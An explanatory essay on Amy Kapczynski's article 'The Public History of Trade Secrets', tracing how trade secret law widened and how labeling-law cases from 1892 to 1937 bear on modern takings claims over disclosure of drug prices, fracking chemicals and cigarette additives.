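# Amy Kapczynski's "The Public History of Trade Secrets" and secrecy around algorithms

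## The article, and how trade secret law widened

*The Public History of Trade Secrets*, by Amy Kapczynski of Yale Law School, is an article about business secrets and the public's right to learn them. The UC Davis Law Review published it in February 2022 (volume 55, beginning at page 1367). Kapczynski wants to explain how trade secret law, which began as a way to settle disputes between competitors and between employers and departing workers, came into conflict with democratic control of markets. She also wants to revive a group of mostly forgotten court decisions in which judges let legislatures make sellers disclose what their products contained. From those decisions she derives a rule, which would cover today's social media algorithms, that government may make disclosure a condition of selling a product or service whenever the information reveals something about its nature.

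Nearly every American state now takes its definition of a trade secret from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, completed the Act in 1979 and revised it in 1985. To be a trade secret under the Act, information must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Its holder must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

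To get a patent, an inventor applies to a government office, shows that the invention is new and publishes a description of it, and in exchange may stop everyone else from using it for a term of years. The holder of a trade secret registers and publishes nothing, doesn't have to show novelty, and keeps the protection for as long as the secret lasts. But the right is weaker, because anyone may discover the same thing independently, or buy the product and work out how it was made (reverse engineering). The holder can act only against people who break a duty of confidence or use improper means, which in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron* include theft, wiretapping and even aerial reconnaissance. Chief Justice Warren Burger called patent law a barrier and trade secret law more of a sieve, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024).

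### Secrets in government hands

When a state orders a company to publish a secret, its police power conflicts with the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment. The police power is a state's general authority to regulate for health, safety, fair dealing and welfare, and requiring sellers to label their goods is an ordinary use of it. The Takings Clause bars government from taking private property without just compensation. Courts also apply it to regulatory takings, where the government seizes nothing but a rule burdens property so heavily that judges treat it as a taking. If a secret formula is property, and printing it on a label destroys its value, the labeling law starts to look like a taking. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets could be property under the clause in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Kapczynski devotes much of her history to trying to show that judges had earlier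 meant something narrower by "property."

Statutes also protect business secrets held by government. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records from federal agencies, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, a wider category that includes information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret. In 1983, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., limited "trade secret" under FOIA to secrets directly linked to the production process. Companies therefore usually claim that their information is confidential commercial information instead, which makes little practical difference because the same exemption covers both. Those opposing release once had to show some competitive harm, which gave the public an opening that, according to Kapczynski, the Supreme Court drastically narrowed in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).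 FOIA also does not apply to private companies, as Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan point out in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (2025), so requesters can get only what an agency already holds.

The Trade Secrets Act of 1948 makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets unless the law authorizes them to. How far this restricts agencies is in dispute. The FOIA exemption allows agencies to withhold information but does not require them to, and Kapczynski thinks that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has discretion to release confidential commercial information. The FDA has maintained for decades that it does not. Christopher Morten of Columbia Law School told the blog Written Description (2022) that early in 2020 the agency announced a drug shortage caused by COVID but would not name the drug or its manufacturer. Morten argues that agencies have more power to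 publish corporate secrets than most lawyers assume. Kapczynski has a stake in this question. She belonged to a group that sued for the FDA's data on eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug that the agency approved against its advisory committee's advice. After more than four years, the group still lacked the full safety and efficacy data.

### From breach of confidence to efficient investment

American courts at first had little sympathy for employers who wanted to keep workers' knowledge to themselves. Under the guild system, an apprentice kept the master's secrets but could practice the craft freely once the apprenticeship ended, and that attitude lasted for a while after the guilds were gone. According to Kapczynski, a Massachusetts court in 1827 refused to enforce a contract that would have stopped a glassmaker from taking his knowledge to a competitor.

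Factories changed trade secret law. Joseph Peabody hired John Norfolk as an engineer in a jute factory, under a contract that required Norfolk to treat the machinery "as sacred" and tell no one about it. According to the complaint, Norfolk then arranged to pass the secret to a man named Cook so that the two could use it themselves. Peabody's executors sought an injunction, and in *Peabody v. Norfolk* (1868), Justice Gray of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court let their suit go forward. He wrote that a person who keeps a manufacturing process secret has no exclusive right to it against the public or against people who learn it in good faith, but "has a property in it" that a court will protect against someone who breaks a contract and a confidence. Cook knew of Norfolk's relationship with Peabody, so his position was no better than Norfolk's.

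Scholars disagree about how much the word "property" matters here. Kapczynski treats it largely as a way around the pleading rules of the day. By calling Peabody's good will property, the court could justify an injunction and also hold that the contract was not an illegal restraint of trade. By her account, the legal scholar Robert Bone finds a firmer commitment to property in the early cases, one that faded only when legal realism came into fashion. *Peabody* offers some support for both readings. Gray called a secret art "a legal subject of property" but denied in the same opinion that its owner could exclude the public. The two readings differ little on what the owner could do in court.

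Kapczynski grants that early judges wanted to reward inventors, but says they had in mind a natural right to the fruits of one's labor, not an incentive to invest. Gray's opening sentence for the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court fits this account less well. It starts from a policy of encouraging invention and commercial enterprise "for the advantage of the public," which sounds more like an incentive.

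The most influential text for the commercial morality view, which holds that trade secret law punishes bad faith and does not protect information as such, is a paragraph by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *E. I. Du Pont de Nemours Powder Co. v. Masland* (1917). DuPont had sued Walter Masland, a former employee who planned to make artificial leather, and the two sides were fighting over whether he could reveal the disputed processes to expert witnesses to defend himself. The Court held that a judge could bar him from doing so while the parties were taking evidence, though he could still talk to his own lawyers, and that the judge could let particular witnesses see the material under suitable precautions. Holmes explained that "property," applied to trade secrets, was "an unanalyzed expression of certain secondary consequences" of the simpler fact that the law demands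 some basic good faith. He reasoned that Masland could deny that DuPont owned any secret, but not that he had accepted DuPont's confidence.

The American Law Institute, a private body that summarizes American common law in volumes called Restatements, adopted much the same view in its 1939 Restatement of Torts. It wrote that trade secret protection rested on a general duty of good faith, not on a property right in ideas or a policy of rewarding secret inventions. It reasoned that many inventions take just as much ingenuity but can no longer be kept secret once the product goes on sale, and trade secret law does nothing for their inventors.

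The Restatement also distinguished trade secrets from ordinary business information, which is important to Kapczynski's argument. One section protected trade secrets, which generally concerned the production of goods, such as a formula or a machine. Another gave weaker protection to ordinary business information, such as the amount of a secret bid, employees' salaries or the launch date of a new model. To protect this information, a company had to show that somebody had used improper means, such as fraud or wiretapping, to advance a rival business. An employee who merely talked about it was not liable without a contract. The Restatement even recognized a privilege to disclose a trade secret in the public interest.

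In practice the line was never clear. Even under the Restatement, a discount code or a list of specialized customers might be a trade secret. Courts had long disagreed about customer lists. California judges protected a laundry's list in 1913, but Kentucky judges refused to protect another laundry's in 1925. By 1953 a federal appeals court was willing to assume that a business could hold as a secret "almost any knowledge or information used in the conduct of one's business."

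Two Supreme Court decisions in 1964 unsettled the field by suggesting that federal patent law might displace state trade secret law entirely. The Court settled the question ten years later in *Kewanee*. Harshaw, a division of Kewanee Oil, grew large synthetic crystals. Several of its employees, who had signed agreements not to disclose its trade secrets, formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which soon grew a 17-inch crystal. A trial court granted Harshaw an injunction under Ohio law, but an appeals court reversed because it found that Ohio's law conflicted with the patent statutes. The Supreme Court held that there was no conflict. Two justices dissented, and IPWatchdog's account supports the result but calls the majority's main reasoning flawed.

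Kapczynski is more interested in Burger's reasons. He named two purposes for trade secret law, commercial ethics and "the encouragement of invention," and tied the second to research spending and to efficiency inside large companies. She concedes that the Court had hinted at something similar as early as 1889. In her view, though, the justices now assumed for the first time that protection does more good than harm, reasoning that competitors would otherwise free-ride on other people's investment.

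That reasoning is the core of the efficiency view, which William Landes, Richard Posner and later Mark Lemley worked out in detail. Information is costly to produce and cheap to copy, so a firm that cannot stop copying will invest too little in producing it. The firm may also waste money guarding what it has, by fortifying its factory or hiring only relatives. A law against misappropriation is cheaper than either. But if the purpose is to protect investment in valuable information, the theory gives no reason to treat a formula differently from a salary list, as the Restatement did. The theory did not start the widening, since the 1953 decision came two decades before *Kewanee*. Kapczynski herself says the scholars justified, and perhaps sped up, a change that business and its lawyers had already started.

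Kapczynski objects that the law measures the wrong kind of value. A secret addictive ingredient is very valuable to the firm that sells it but does harm overall. Courts that reasoned in moral terms readily refused to protect the secrets of quack medicines, but a test of economic value to the holder gives them no obvious reason to refuse. Buccafusco and colleagues, who count her among several critics of secrecy, agree that the legal tests show only that a firm privately values its information. They also accept the incentive argument, so in their view the same law encourages useful work and hides harmful conduct.

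### The modern statutes and the claims companies make under them

Business lawyers had campaigned for a uniform law since the scare of 1964, and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act was the result. Its drafters cited *Kewanee* at the start and made "information" the general term, with formulas and processes as examples. They covered the short-lived facts that the Restatement had left out, and "negative" knowledge, such as a firm's finding that a method does not work. They stopped treating the money and effort a firm had spent as a factor, so a secret that cost almost nothing to produce could qualify. By Kapczynski's count, forty-nine states have adopted the Act in some form.

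Sharon Sandeen, a specialist in trade secret law, reads the Act differently. The Restatement had given judges six loose factors, none of them decisive. The Act replaced these with firm requirements, which Sandeen argues made plaintiffs prove more than before. She also thinks commentators are wrong to say the Act erased the line between trade secrets and ordinary business information, and Kapczynski accepts that she may be right. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, because the Act widened what companies can claim as trade secrets but also made those claims harder to prove in court.

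Congress also passed federal trade secret laws. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made some thefts of trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies bring civil suits in federal court while leaving state law in place. Eli Lilly, Microsoft, Intel and Monsanto were among the firms that lobbied for the 2016 law. Meanwhile, secrecy had become more valuable to software companies. Buccafusco and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court's ban on patenting abstract ideas made programs hard to patent, and that copyright does not cover what a program does.

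Some of the resulting claims cover information very different from a secret jute process. IBM, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Oracle have all argued that their workforce diversity figures are protectable secrets. Google made the same claim about how much water and energy a new data center in North Carolina would use and how many people it would employ. Lyft claimed as trade secrets the zip codes where it picked up and dropped off passengers, data that could help show whether drivers avoid certain neighborhoods.

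Companies do not always win such claims. In 2018 Washington State's highest court accepted that Lyft's zip code data was probably a trade secret, but held that the company could block its release only by proving that disclosure was clearly against the public interest and would do substantial and irreparable harm. In 2001 a federal appeals court rejected airbag manufacturers' claim that the performance characteristics of their airbags were trade secrets. Bank of America failed in 2009 to keep its executive bonus figures from New York's government because a judge found that it had not guarded them closely enough. But in 2000 Ohio's supreme court agreed that the source of a landfill operator's toxic waste was a trade secret and denied a county's request for the records.

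Two broader statistical studies that Kapczynski cites also found that owners of alleged trade secrets won a little under half the time in federal court, and that the people they accused won more than half the time in state court. She responds that the possibility of winning in court does little for people who cannot afford a lawsuit, and that defeating a secrecy claim requires facts about the business that outsiders seldom have. Most trade secret cases are also between employers and their current or former employees, so win rates are poor evidence of what happens when a company tells a city clerk or a federal agency that a document is secret and nobody sues.

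## The case for letting the public know

Under Kapczynski's rule, outsiders would not have to disprove a company's claim of secrecy, because the rule covers even genuine trade secrets. She draws the rule from challenges to labeling laws between 1892 and 1937, most of which the sellers lost.

States passed the labeling laws in response to widespread fraud. In the late nineteenth century, chemists found ground-up soap and a poisonous mercury compound in chocolate, and chalk or plaster of paris in flour. The makers of "patent" medicines, which often contained alcohol or opium, told neither doctors nor patients what was in them. Manufacturers challenged the laws in court, arguing that the laws cost a great deal for little benefit and took their property by exposing their secrets. Kapczynski thinks it telling that judges upheld the labeling laws, because judges of that period struck down many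 other laws on labor and business as violations of property and contract rights.

### Lard, stock food and patent medicine

An 1891 Minnesota law required anyone selling a lard substitute to label it as one and list the "names and approximate proportions" of its ingredients. Knut Aslesen sold a mixture of beef stearine and cottonseed oil without the label, and the state prosecuted him. At his trial he offered to prove that the mixture was wholesome and nutritious, and that nobody had ever sold it as lard. The court refused to hear the evidence and convicted him.

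In *State v. Aslesen* (1892), Justice Mitchell of the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the evidence was irrelevant. He reasoned that ordinary buyers could not tell what such mixtures contained, and that food that suits one person may harm another. Many people also disliked cottonseed oil, and the state could help them avoid it whether or not they had good reason. Mitchell rejected the claim that the law deprived sellers of property without due process, writing that "no man has a constitutional right to keep secret the composition" of food he sells to the public.

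He was following *Stolz v. Thompson* (1890), in which Justice Dickinson of the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law requiring baking powder labels to disclose alum. Dickinson said it made no difference whether alum was harmful or people merely believed it was. He added that a seller had no constitutional right to "any additional market value" gained by concealing what a product was. That reasoning comes close to answering the modern complaint that disclosure destroys a secret's value. But the law made sellers name only one ingredient, and neither Minnesota opinion mentions a secret recipe that competitors might copy.

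In *In re Ware* (1892), however, the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Minnesota limited the state's label law. Judge Sanborn ruled that without proof that alum was harmful, Minnesota could not apply the law to baking powder shipped from another state and still in its original packages. He relied on Congress's power over interstate commerce, not on property rights. Still, for a time a state had to prove danger before it could enforce a label requirement on some goods.

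The U.S. Supreme Court took up the subject twenty years later. Marion Savage of Minneapolis sold "International Stock Food," which he made from medicinal roots, herbs, seeds and barks by a secret formula. A 1907 Indiana law required animal feed to carry a label naming the ingredients and guaranteeing minimum percentages of fat and protein. Savage insisted that his product was a medicine, not a feed. He also complained that the law would make him reveal valuable trade secrets "without compensation and without due process of law."

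In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Savage v. Jones* (1912), Justice Charles Evans Hughes upheld the Indiana law as a way to prevent fraud, and called the list of ingredients and nutrients "a requirement of obvious propriety." Most of his opinion deals with whether Indiana was interfering with interstate commerce or with the federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Hughes did not decide whether a state could also demand a secret formula, because Indiana required Savage to list the ingredients but not to reveal how he combined them. The summary at the head of the official report lists this as an open question, at least for a harmless mixture whose value lies in the mixing. Kapczynski acknowledges that Hughes stated the principle mildly, and relies on later cases to extend it.

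She turns next to New York City, where the board of health required anyone selling patent medicines to register the names of the active ingredients with the health department. Officials had to keep the names confidential, except to enforce the law. E. Fougera & Co., an importer, had a large stock of foreign medicines when the ordinance passed. It did not know what was in them, and the manufacturers would not say. The company argued that the ordinance was arbitrary, exceeded the board's powers, conflicted with federal law and made dealers give evidence against themselves.

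Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals rejected most of these objections in *E. Fougera & Co. v. City of New York* (1918). He wrote that disclosure to health officials was a reasonable way to protect the public, and that the court did not have to agree that the ordinance was wise. He quoted Mitchell's sentence about food and said it was even more plainly true of drugs.

The court affirmed an injunction against the ordinance and struck all of it down, but Kapczynski reports that the court upheld the law. The ordinance would have stopped dealers from selling medicines they already owned if they could not find out the ingredients, and Cardozo held that the legislature had not given the board of health that power. Kapczynski mentions existing stock, but she presents it as a narrow exception to a law that survived. Three of the seven judges thought the ordinance had too little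 to do with public health to be constitutional. So Cardozo's comments on disclosure had four votes, and the outcome did not depend on them.

Two passages she relies on also give her less support in context. Cardozo wrote that a medicine dealer "makes his own choice" about whether to do business on the city's terms. Kapczynski presents this as his answer to sellers who objected to giving up secrets to enter the market, but he was answering the objection about self-incrimination. She also says he counted the confidentiality of the register against the ordinance. He did write that disclosure to everyone might protect people better, but he added that it would make the hardship more severe. The opinion is good support for telling a regulator what a medicine contains, but it is harder to say whether Cardozo would have approved of printing a secret formula on the bottle.

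### Syrup and fertilizer

"Mary Jane" was a table syrup made of 85 percent corn syrup, 10 percent molasses and 5 percent sorghum. The Kansas board of health ordered its maker, the Corn Products Refining Company, to print the percentage of each ingredient on the main label. The company objected that its syrup was harmless and its formula secret. It argued that the order was therefore "a taking of its property without due process of law."

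The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this claim in a single paragraph of *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919). Justice Mahlon Pitney thought it "too plain for argument" that no one has a constitutional right to sell goods without giving the buyer "fair information of what it is that is being sold." A manufacturer could keep its compounds and processes secret, but the state could require, "in promotion of fair dealing," that "the nature of the product be fairly set forth."

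Here the seller did claim a secret formula, and the Court ranked it below the state's power to inform buyers. Pitney asked for no evidence that the syrup was dangerous or that anyone in Kansas had been fooled by it. He accepted that the label would help keep buyers from being misled about the syrup's wholesomeness or food value. But the new label would reveal only the proportions, because the old one already named the corn syrup, molasses and sorghum. Pitney also said the rule was meant to prevent adulteration and misbranding, so a company today could argue that he was approving a remedy for a kind of fraud.

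The 1937 case is harder to explain away. South Carolina already required fertilizer makers to state the percentages of phosphoric acid, nitrogen and potash in each bag. In 1936 it passed an "open formula" amendment, which also required a tag on the bag stating how many pounds of each plant-food material went into every hundred pounds of the mixture. Manufacturers sued ten days before the amendment took effect, claiming it violated the Fourteenth Amendment. They said they had spent millions of dollars developing secret formulas, which competitors could now copy and farmers could mix at home. In their brief, they argued that one tag on one sack would destroy a formula's value forever, and pointed out that the law's defenders did not claim the fertilizer was harmful, adulterated or misbranded.

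Justice James McReynolds, who usually opposed economic regulation, upheld the amendment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Fertilizer Assn., Inc. v. Bradley* (1937). He answered the objection about secret formulas by quoting Pitney's sentence about the nature of the product. He wrote that the same principle covered fertilizer that the companies had made before the amendment passed. In a footnote, he reproduced the trial judges' finding that the law met a real need by giving farmers useful information.

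No state official or state court had yet interpreted the amendment, so McReynolds accepted the trial judges' reading, which let a tag give the average contents of the factory pile from which workers had filled the sack. These piles ranged from 100 to 5,000 tons. Averaging made the disclosure less exact, but a company that mixed every pile to the same recipe would still have to publish its plant-food materials and their quantities. It would not have to publish its methods of mixing and curing. McReynolds did not dispute that the companies would lose secret formulas, but he held that the loss gave them no constitutional claim.

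Kapczynski relies on this case more than any other because the formulas were trade secrets even by the narrow standards of the old common law. The case supports most of the conclusions she draws from it, but McReynolds dealt with the secrets in two sentences and a quotation, which leaves a modern judge little reasoning to follow. She would answer that the justices said so little because they thought the point obvious.

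### The rule and how far the cases support it

Under Kapczynski's rule, any law that informs the public about the nature of a product or service on sale would face only rational basis review. This is the most lenient constitutional test, and a law passes it if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. The government would not have to prove danger or fraud, or show that the public gains more than the company loses, and it would owe no compensation. She reasons that a state sets the terms on which anyone may do business there, so a seller that values its secret more than access to the market can stay out.

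Kapczynski would apply the rule to every kind of secret, including product formulas. She would also apply it where an agency had promised a company confidentiality, because she doubts that an agency can waive the public's right to know.

Other areas of law fit this view. Courts have long held companies liable for failing to warn customers of a danger, and a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the danger is a trade secret. Judges can order a firm to reveal secrets when a lawsuit depends on them. Under the First Amendment, governments may require sellers to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. Kapczynski adds that economists also think markets work better when buyers are well informed.

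The main legal difficulty is that the sellers made a due process claim, while companies now make takings claims. The sellers relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. A judge in a due process case decides whether the state may act at all, but a judge in a takings case can accept that the state may act and still make it pay, as when it takes land for a road. A reasonable labeling law could therefore still require compensation.

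This distinction was less clear in the old cases than it is in theory. Savage complained that Indiana offered no compensation, and the syrup company used the word "taking." The Takings Clause also applies to the states only through the Fourteenth Amendment. But every company that sued sought an injunction against the law, and none asked to be paid for its secret.

The decisions also predate the test courts now use. In *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three factors when a company claims a regulation has taken its property: the economic impact, the interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. A firm whose formula suddenly becomes worthless has a serious argument on the first two.

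Kapczynski replies that the labeling decisions are still good law and that the Supreme Court cited the syrup case with approval in *Monsanto* (1984). She would confine *Monsanto* to cases where Congress has promised secrecy. She also cites federal courts that used similar reasoning after 1978 to uphold the federal pesticide law. In 1981 one of them told Chevron that it could keep its test data to itself, but not while selling the pesticides across state lines. The fertilizer decision also supports her on expectations, because it let South Carolina apply its law to goods that the companies had made under the old rules. But in a case about cigarette ingredients, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that Massachusetts could not make revealing trade secrets a condition of selling a legal product.

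The rule's breadth is a separate problem. The labeling cases were about what was in the package, but Kapczynski sometimes extends the principle to any information "relevant to" goods and services. On that basis, she includes the prices that drug companies negotiate with insurers and other middlemen, because those prices affect patients' co-payments and premiums. Patients have good reason to care about them, but a confidential discount is not obviously part of "the nature of the product" in Pitney's sense.

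Her other leading example is fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals deep underground to release natural gas. Fracking also fits the labeling cases awkwardly, because the people who most want to know about the chemicals are neighbors worried about their groundwater rather than customers buying gas. A state could defend disclosure as a health measure, as New York City did with medicines. But that defense relies on a possible danger, and her rule is attractive because it lets a state require disclosure without showing one.

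### What the threat of a lawsuit does

Kapczynski thinks constitutional protection for trade secrets has its largest effect before any judge rules, because it changes which laws legislatures pass and how officials enforce them. Her best example is Nevada, where unions of culinary workers, which help manage their members' health plans, backed a bill to make drug prices public. Its drafters expected a claim of trade secrecy, so they wrote into the law that these prices were not trade secrets under state law.

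The drug industry promptly sued, alleging that the state had taken its property. The attorney general's office and the legislature then reinterpreted the law, against its plain meaning, to forbid the release of any data that counted as a trade secret. The companies dropped the suit in 2018. Other states had already retreated similarly, typically by collecting prices for regulators and withholding from the public whatever companies called secret. When Kapczynski wrote, no state published a full account of what medicines really cost.

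Fracking laws followed the same pattern. More than a decade after the first state disclosure law, Kapczynski found no state that made a company identify a chemical it considered a trade secret. In some states a company could claim the exemption by checking a box. Between April 2011 and December 2012, companies in Texas claimed secrecy 10,120 times in reports on 12,140 fracking operations. One report may contain several claims, so these figures do not show what share of operations involved a secret chemical, but companies plainly used the exemption often. Halliburton and others kept their chemicals secret even after accidents that had probably contaminated drinking water.

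Nevada is strong evidence for her view, because officials gave way soon after a lawsuit that alleged a taking. The fracking figures are weaker evidence, because they show how often companies used an exemption but not why legislators created it, and ordinary lobbying could explain that just as well. Not every state retreated, either. Montana passed a law that makes companies prove their claims of secrecy. Wyoming's highest court adopted a narrow definition of trade secrets in a 2014 case over public requests for the names of fracking chemicals, and it did not mention takings in its opinion.

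### Who should decide

Kapczynski limits her argument to laws that inform the public. She leaves aside laws that give secrets to competitors to restructure a market, such as those requiring social media companies to share user data with rivals or drug companies to share their methods of making vaccines. The boundary is not sharp, because competitors can read labels too, as the fertilizer makers complained and she admits. The two kinds of law differ mainly in the government's purpose, and a legislature can easily say that it means to inform the public.

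She also concedes that governments might use the power badly, for example by publishing so much that companies stop gathering data or developing new formulas. She replies that in a democracy the public has the right to make that choice, even unwisely. Mitchell made much the same point to the lard sellers in 1892, when he wrote that the only appeal against an unwise labeling law was to public opinion and the vote. A company could accept all of this and still ask for compensation, because the Takings Clause sometimes requires the public to pay for a policy it is free to choose.

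## The case for protecting secrets as property

Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is published. After a formula appears on a label, its owner cannot sue the people who use it, and no court can make it secret again. By comparison, a factory owner who must install safety equipment loses money but keeps the factory. Companies therefore see some disclosure laws as closer to confiscation than to regulation, and they argue that the public should compensate them under the Takings Clause.

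Kedem, Handwerker and colleagues, lawyers for the drug industry's trade association PhRMA, argue in their 2026 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court that a company forced to publish its secrets loses the information that makes its products competitive and gives it a reason to enter the market. Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which sides with the companies, argues in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026) that legislators like disclosure because it costs the government almost nothing, so voters never see the trade-offs. Having to pay compensation would force legislators to consider the cost.

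### Incentives and sharing

Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School set out the economic case in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (2008). He makes the familiar argument that firms will do more research if rivals cannot take the results, and the more surprising one that protecting secrets can lead people to share more information. Suppose an inventor has found a better way to cool molten glass but owns no factory. A manufacturer will not pay for the idea before hearing it, and has no need to pay afterward. Trade secret law lets the inventor explain the process in confidence and sue if the manufacturer uses it anyway. It also lets firms tell suppliers and employees things that they would otherwise confine to a few trusted people.

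This theory does not by itself imply a constitutional right against disclosure laws. Lemley defends trade secrets as intellectual property, which he distinguishes from traditional property, and he is concerned with people who steal secrets or break a confidence. A legislature could accept his whole argument about incentives and still decide that people should know what is in their food. Requiring disclosure might reduce investment in new recipes, just as taxing profits reduces some investment.

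Kapczynski nonetheless thinks that the efficiency view prepared the way for constitutional protection. If trade secret law punishes only bad faith, a legislator who publishes a secret has done nothing wrong, but if it protects valuable investments, the legislator has destroyed value much as a thief would. This may well be how lawyers came to think, but the Supreme Court's opinion in *Monsanto* is weak evidence for it. By her own account, the justices appealed to Blackstone and Locke, who are better known for the idea that people own the products of their labor than for any theory of investment.

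### Epstein's takings argument

Richard Epstein, then at the University of Chicago, made the missing constitutional argument in *The Constitutional Protection of Trade Secrets Under the Takings Clause* (2004). Tobacco companies had hired him in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the Massachusetts cigarette case, so he was not neutral.

Epstein treats the power to exclude others as the core of property. The owner of a secret has that power while the secret lasts, and a government that publishes the secret permanently destroys that power, even though officials have taken nothing physical. He also objects to letting a government avoid payment by announcing its plans in advance. On that logic, a city could pass an ordinance saying that it might seize houses and then pay nothing to anyone who bought one afterward.

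The objection about advance notice is strong, but the point about exclusion can be disputed. A landowner can keep everyone out, but trade secret law allows reverse engineering. Because the owner never had a right to exclude everyone from the secret, a legislature that makes it public arguably takes away nothing the owner had. A defender of Epstein could answer that reverse engineering takes skill and sometimes fails, whereas a state can order the company to disclose the secret.

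### *Monsanto* and its three periods

The Supreme Court took a middle position in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A 1947 law requires companies to register pesticides with the federal government before selling them and to support their applications with toxicology studies and similar data. Public interest groups wanted the data to judge the products' safety. Competitors wanted to rely on it to register the same chemicals without repeating the tests. Congress rewrote the rules on access in 1972 and 1978, and Monsanto sued, claiming the new rules took its trade secrets.

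The government conceded that some of the data were trade secrets and that Monsanto had a property interest in them. The justices decided the property question anyway, in Monsanto's favor. Kapczynski, following the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, finds their reasoning careless. The justices relied on the 1939 Restatement's definition of a trade secret, although the Restatement denied that trade secrets were property. They also cited three Missouri cases, only one of which, from 1917, used the word "property."

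The justices then applied the Penn Central test to decide whether the government had taken anything. The decisive factor was whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy when it submitted the data.

Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not mention disclosure. Monsanto pointed to the Trade Secrets Act of 1948, but the justices said the Act did not guarantee confidentiality. They reasoned that without "an express promise," a company in an industry that had long worried the public should have known that Congress might choose disclosure. Publishing data submitted before October 1972 would therefore not be a taking.

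From 1972 to 1978, if a company marked its data as a trade secret, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not publish the data or use them to approve a competitor's product without the company's consent. Because the statute explicitly promised this, the Supreme Court held that breaking the promise could be a taking. But the Court would not forbid publication, and held that Monsanto would have to sue for compensation afterward.

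The 1978 amendments let the EPA publish health, safety and environmental data, even if secret, but generally not manufacturing processes. They also barred competitors from relying on a company's new data for ten years. A company that submitted data after 1978 knew these terms, and one that valued its secrets more than American sales could sell its pesticides abroad instead. The justices held that if the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, giving up data in return for "the economic advantages of a registration can hardly be called a taking."

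Companies cite *Monsanto* as proof that the Constitution protects their secrets. Kapczynski reads the case much more narrowly, to mean that the Takings Clause applies only when the government has expressly promised secrecy before it receives the information. A few courts soon read it the same way, including a federal court in New Jersey in 1985, in a dispute over hazardous chemicals in workplaces. The justices' holding on the years before 1972 fits this reading well, because they found no taking where there was no promise. But they also stressed that the government had long regulated pesticides, so a company in a lightly regulated industry could argue that it had good reason to expect secrecy even without a promise.

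Kapczynski also mentions an even narrower reading, under which *Monsanto* applies only to competitors' use of data. A footnote in the opinion supports this reading. The justices explained that if publication shows that a pesticide has harmful side effects and its sales fall, the company has lost customers but not its edge over competitors, so the government has not taken a trade secret. This reading works well for safety data but less well for a recipe, because publishing a recipe gives customers and competitors the same information.

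### Cigarettes in Massachusetts

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand of cigarette, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking publication could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit struck down the ingredient requirement as an uncompensated taking.

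The judges reasoned that *Monsanto* did not save the law because the company in that case had received a valuable benefit in exchange for its data, while Massachusetts offered the tobacco companies only permission to keep selling a legal product. They also distinguished *Corn Products*, the 1919 table syrup case. That case does differ, since the syrup company was fighting only over percentages, and the case came three years before the Supreme Court first held that a regulation could go far enough to become a taking.

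Kapczynski replies that the First Circuit ignored *National Fertilizer*, the 1937 case in which South Carolina made companies reveal formulas that were actually secret. The omission is serious because the case came after the Supreme Court had recognized regulatory takings, and the fertilizer companies' loss was much like the tobacco companies'. But it was a due process case, so the First Circuit could have distinguished it on that ground.

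Kapczynski's account of *Monsanto* also weakens the First Circuit's point about benefits. Monsanto could not sell the pesticide without submitting its data, so its registration, too, was little more than permission to sell. But Monsanto also received ten years of exclusive use of new data, and Massachusetts offered nothing comparable.

### Drug prices in Oregon

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a different view in August 2025. The case concerned a 2018 Oregon law on drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment and whose list price rose by 10 percent or more in a year. For each drug, manufacturers must report their costs, revenue and profit, the highest prices charged abroad, and the factors behind the increase. Oregon posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.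 By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to PhRMA, and Oregon had not published any of them.

PhRMA brought a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid as written, seeking a ruling that the state would have to pay every time it published a secret in the public interest. A trial judge agreed in 2024 and found that all three Penn Central factors favored the companies. The appeals court reversed that ruling in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), and its judges disagreed only on free speech (see the opinions of Koh and Bea).

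Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, accepted that trade secrets are property but found that none of the three factors supported PhRMA. On expectations, she noted that governments have long regulated drugs and Oregon has allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest since it adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in 1987. Companies that reported to Oregon knew the terms, just as Monsanto did after 1978, and they could choose not to sell there.

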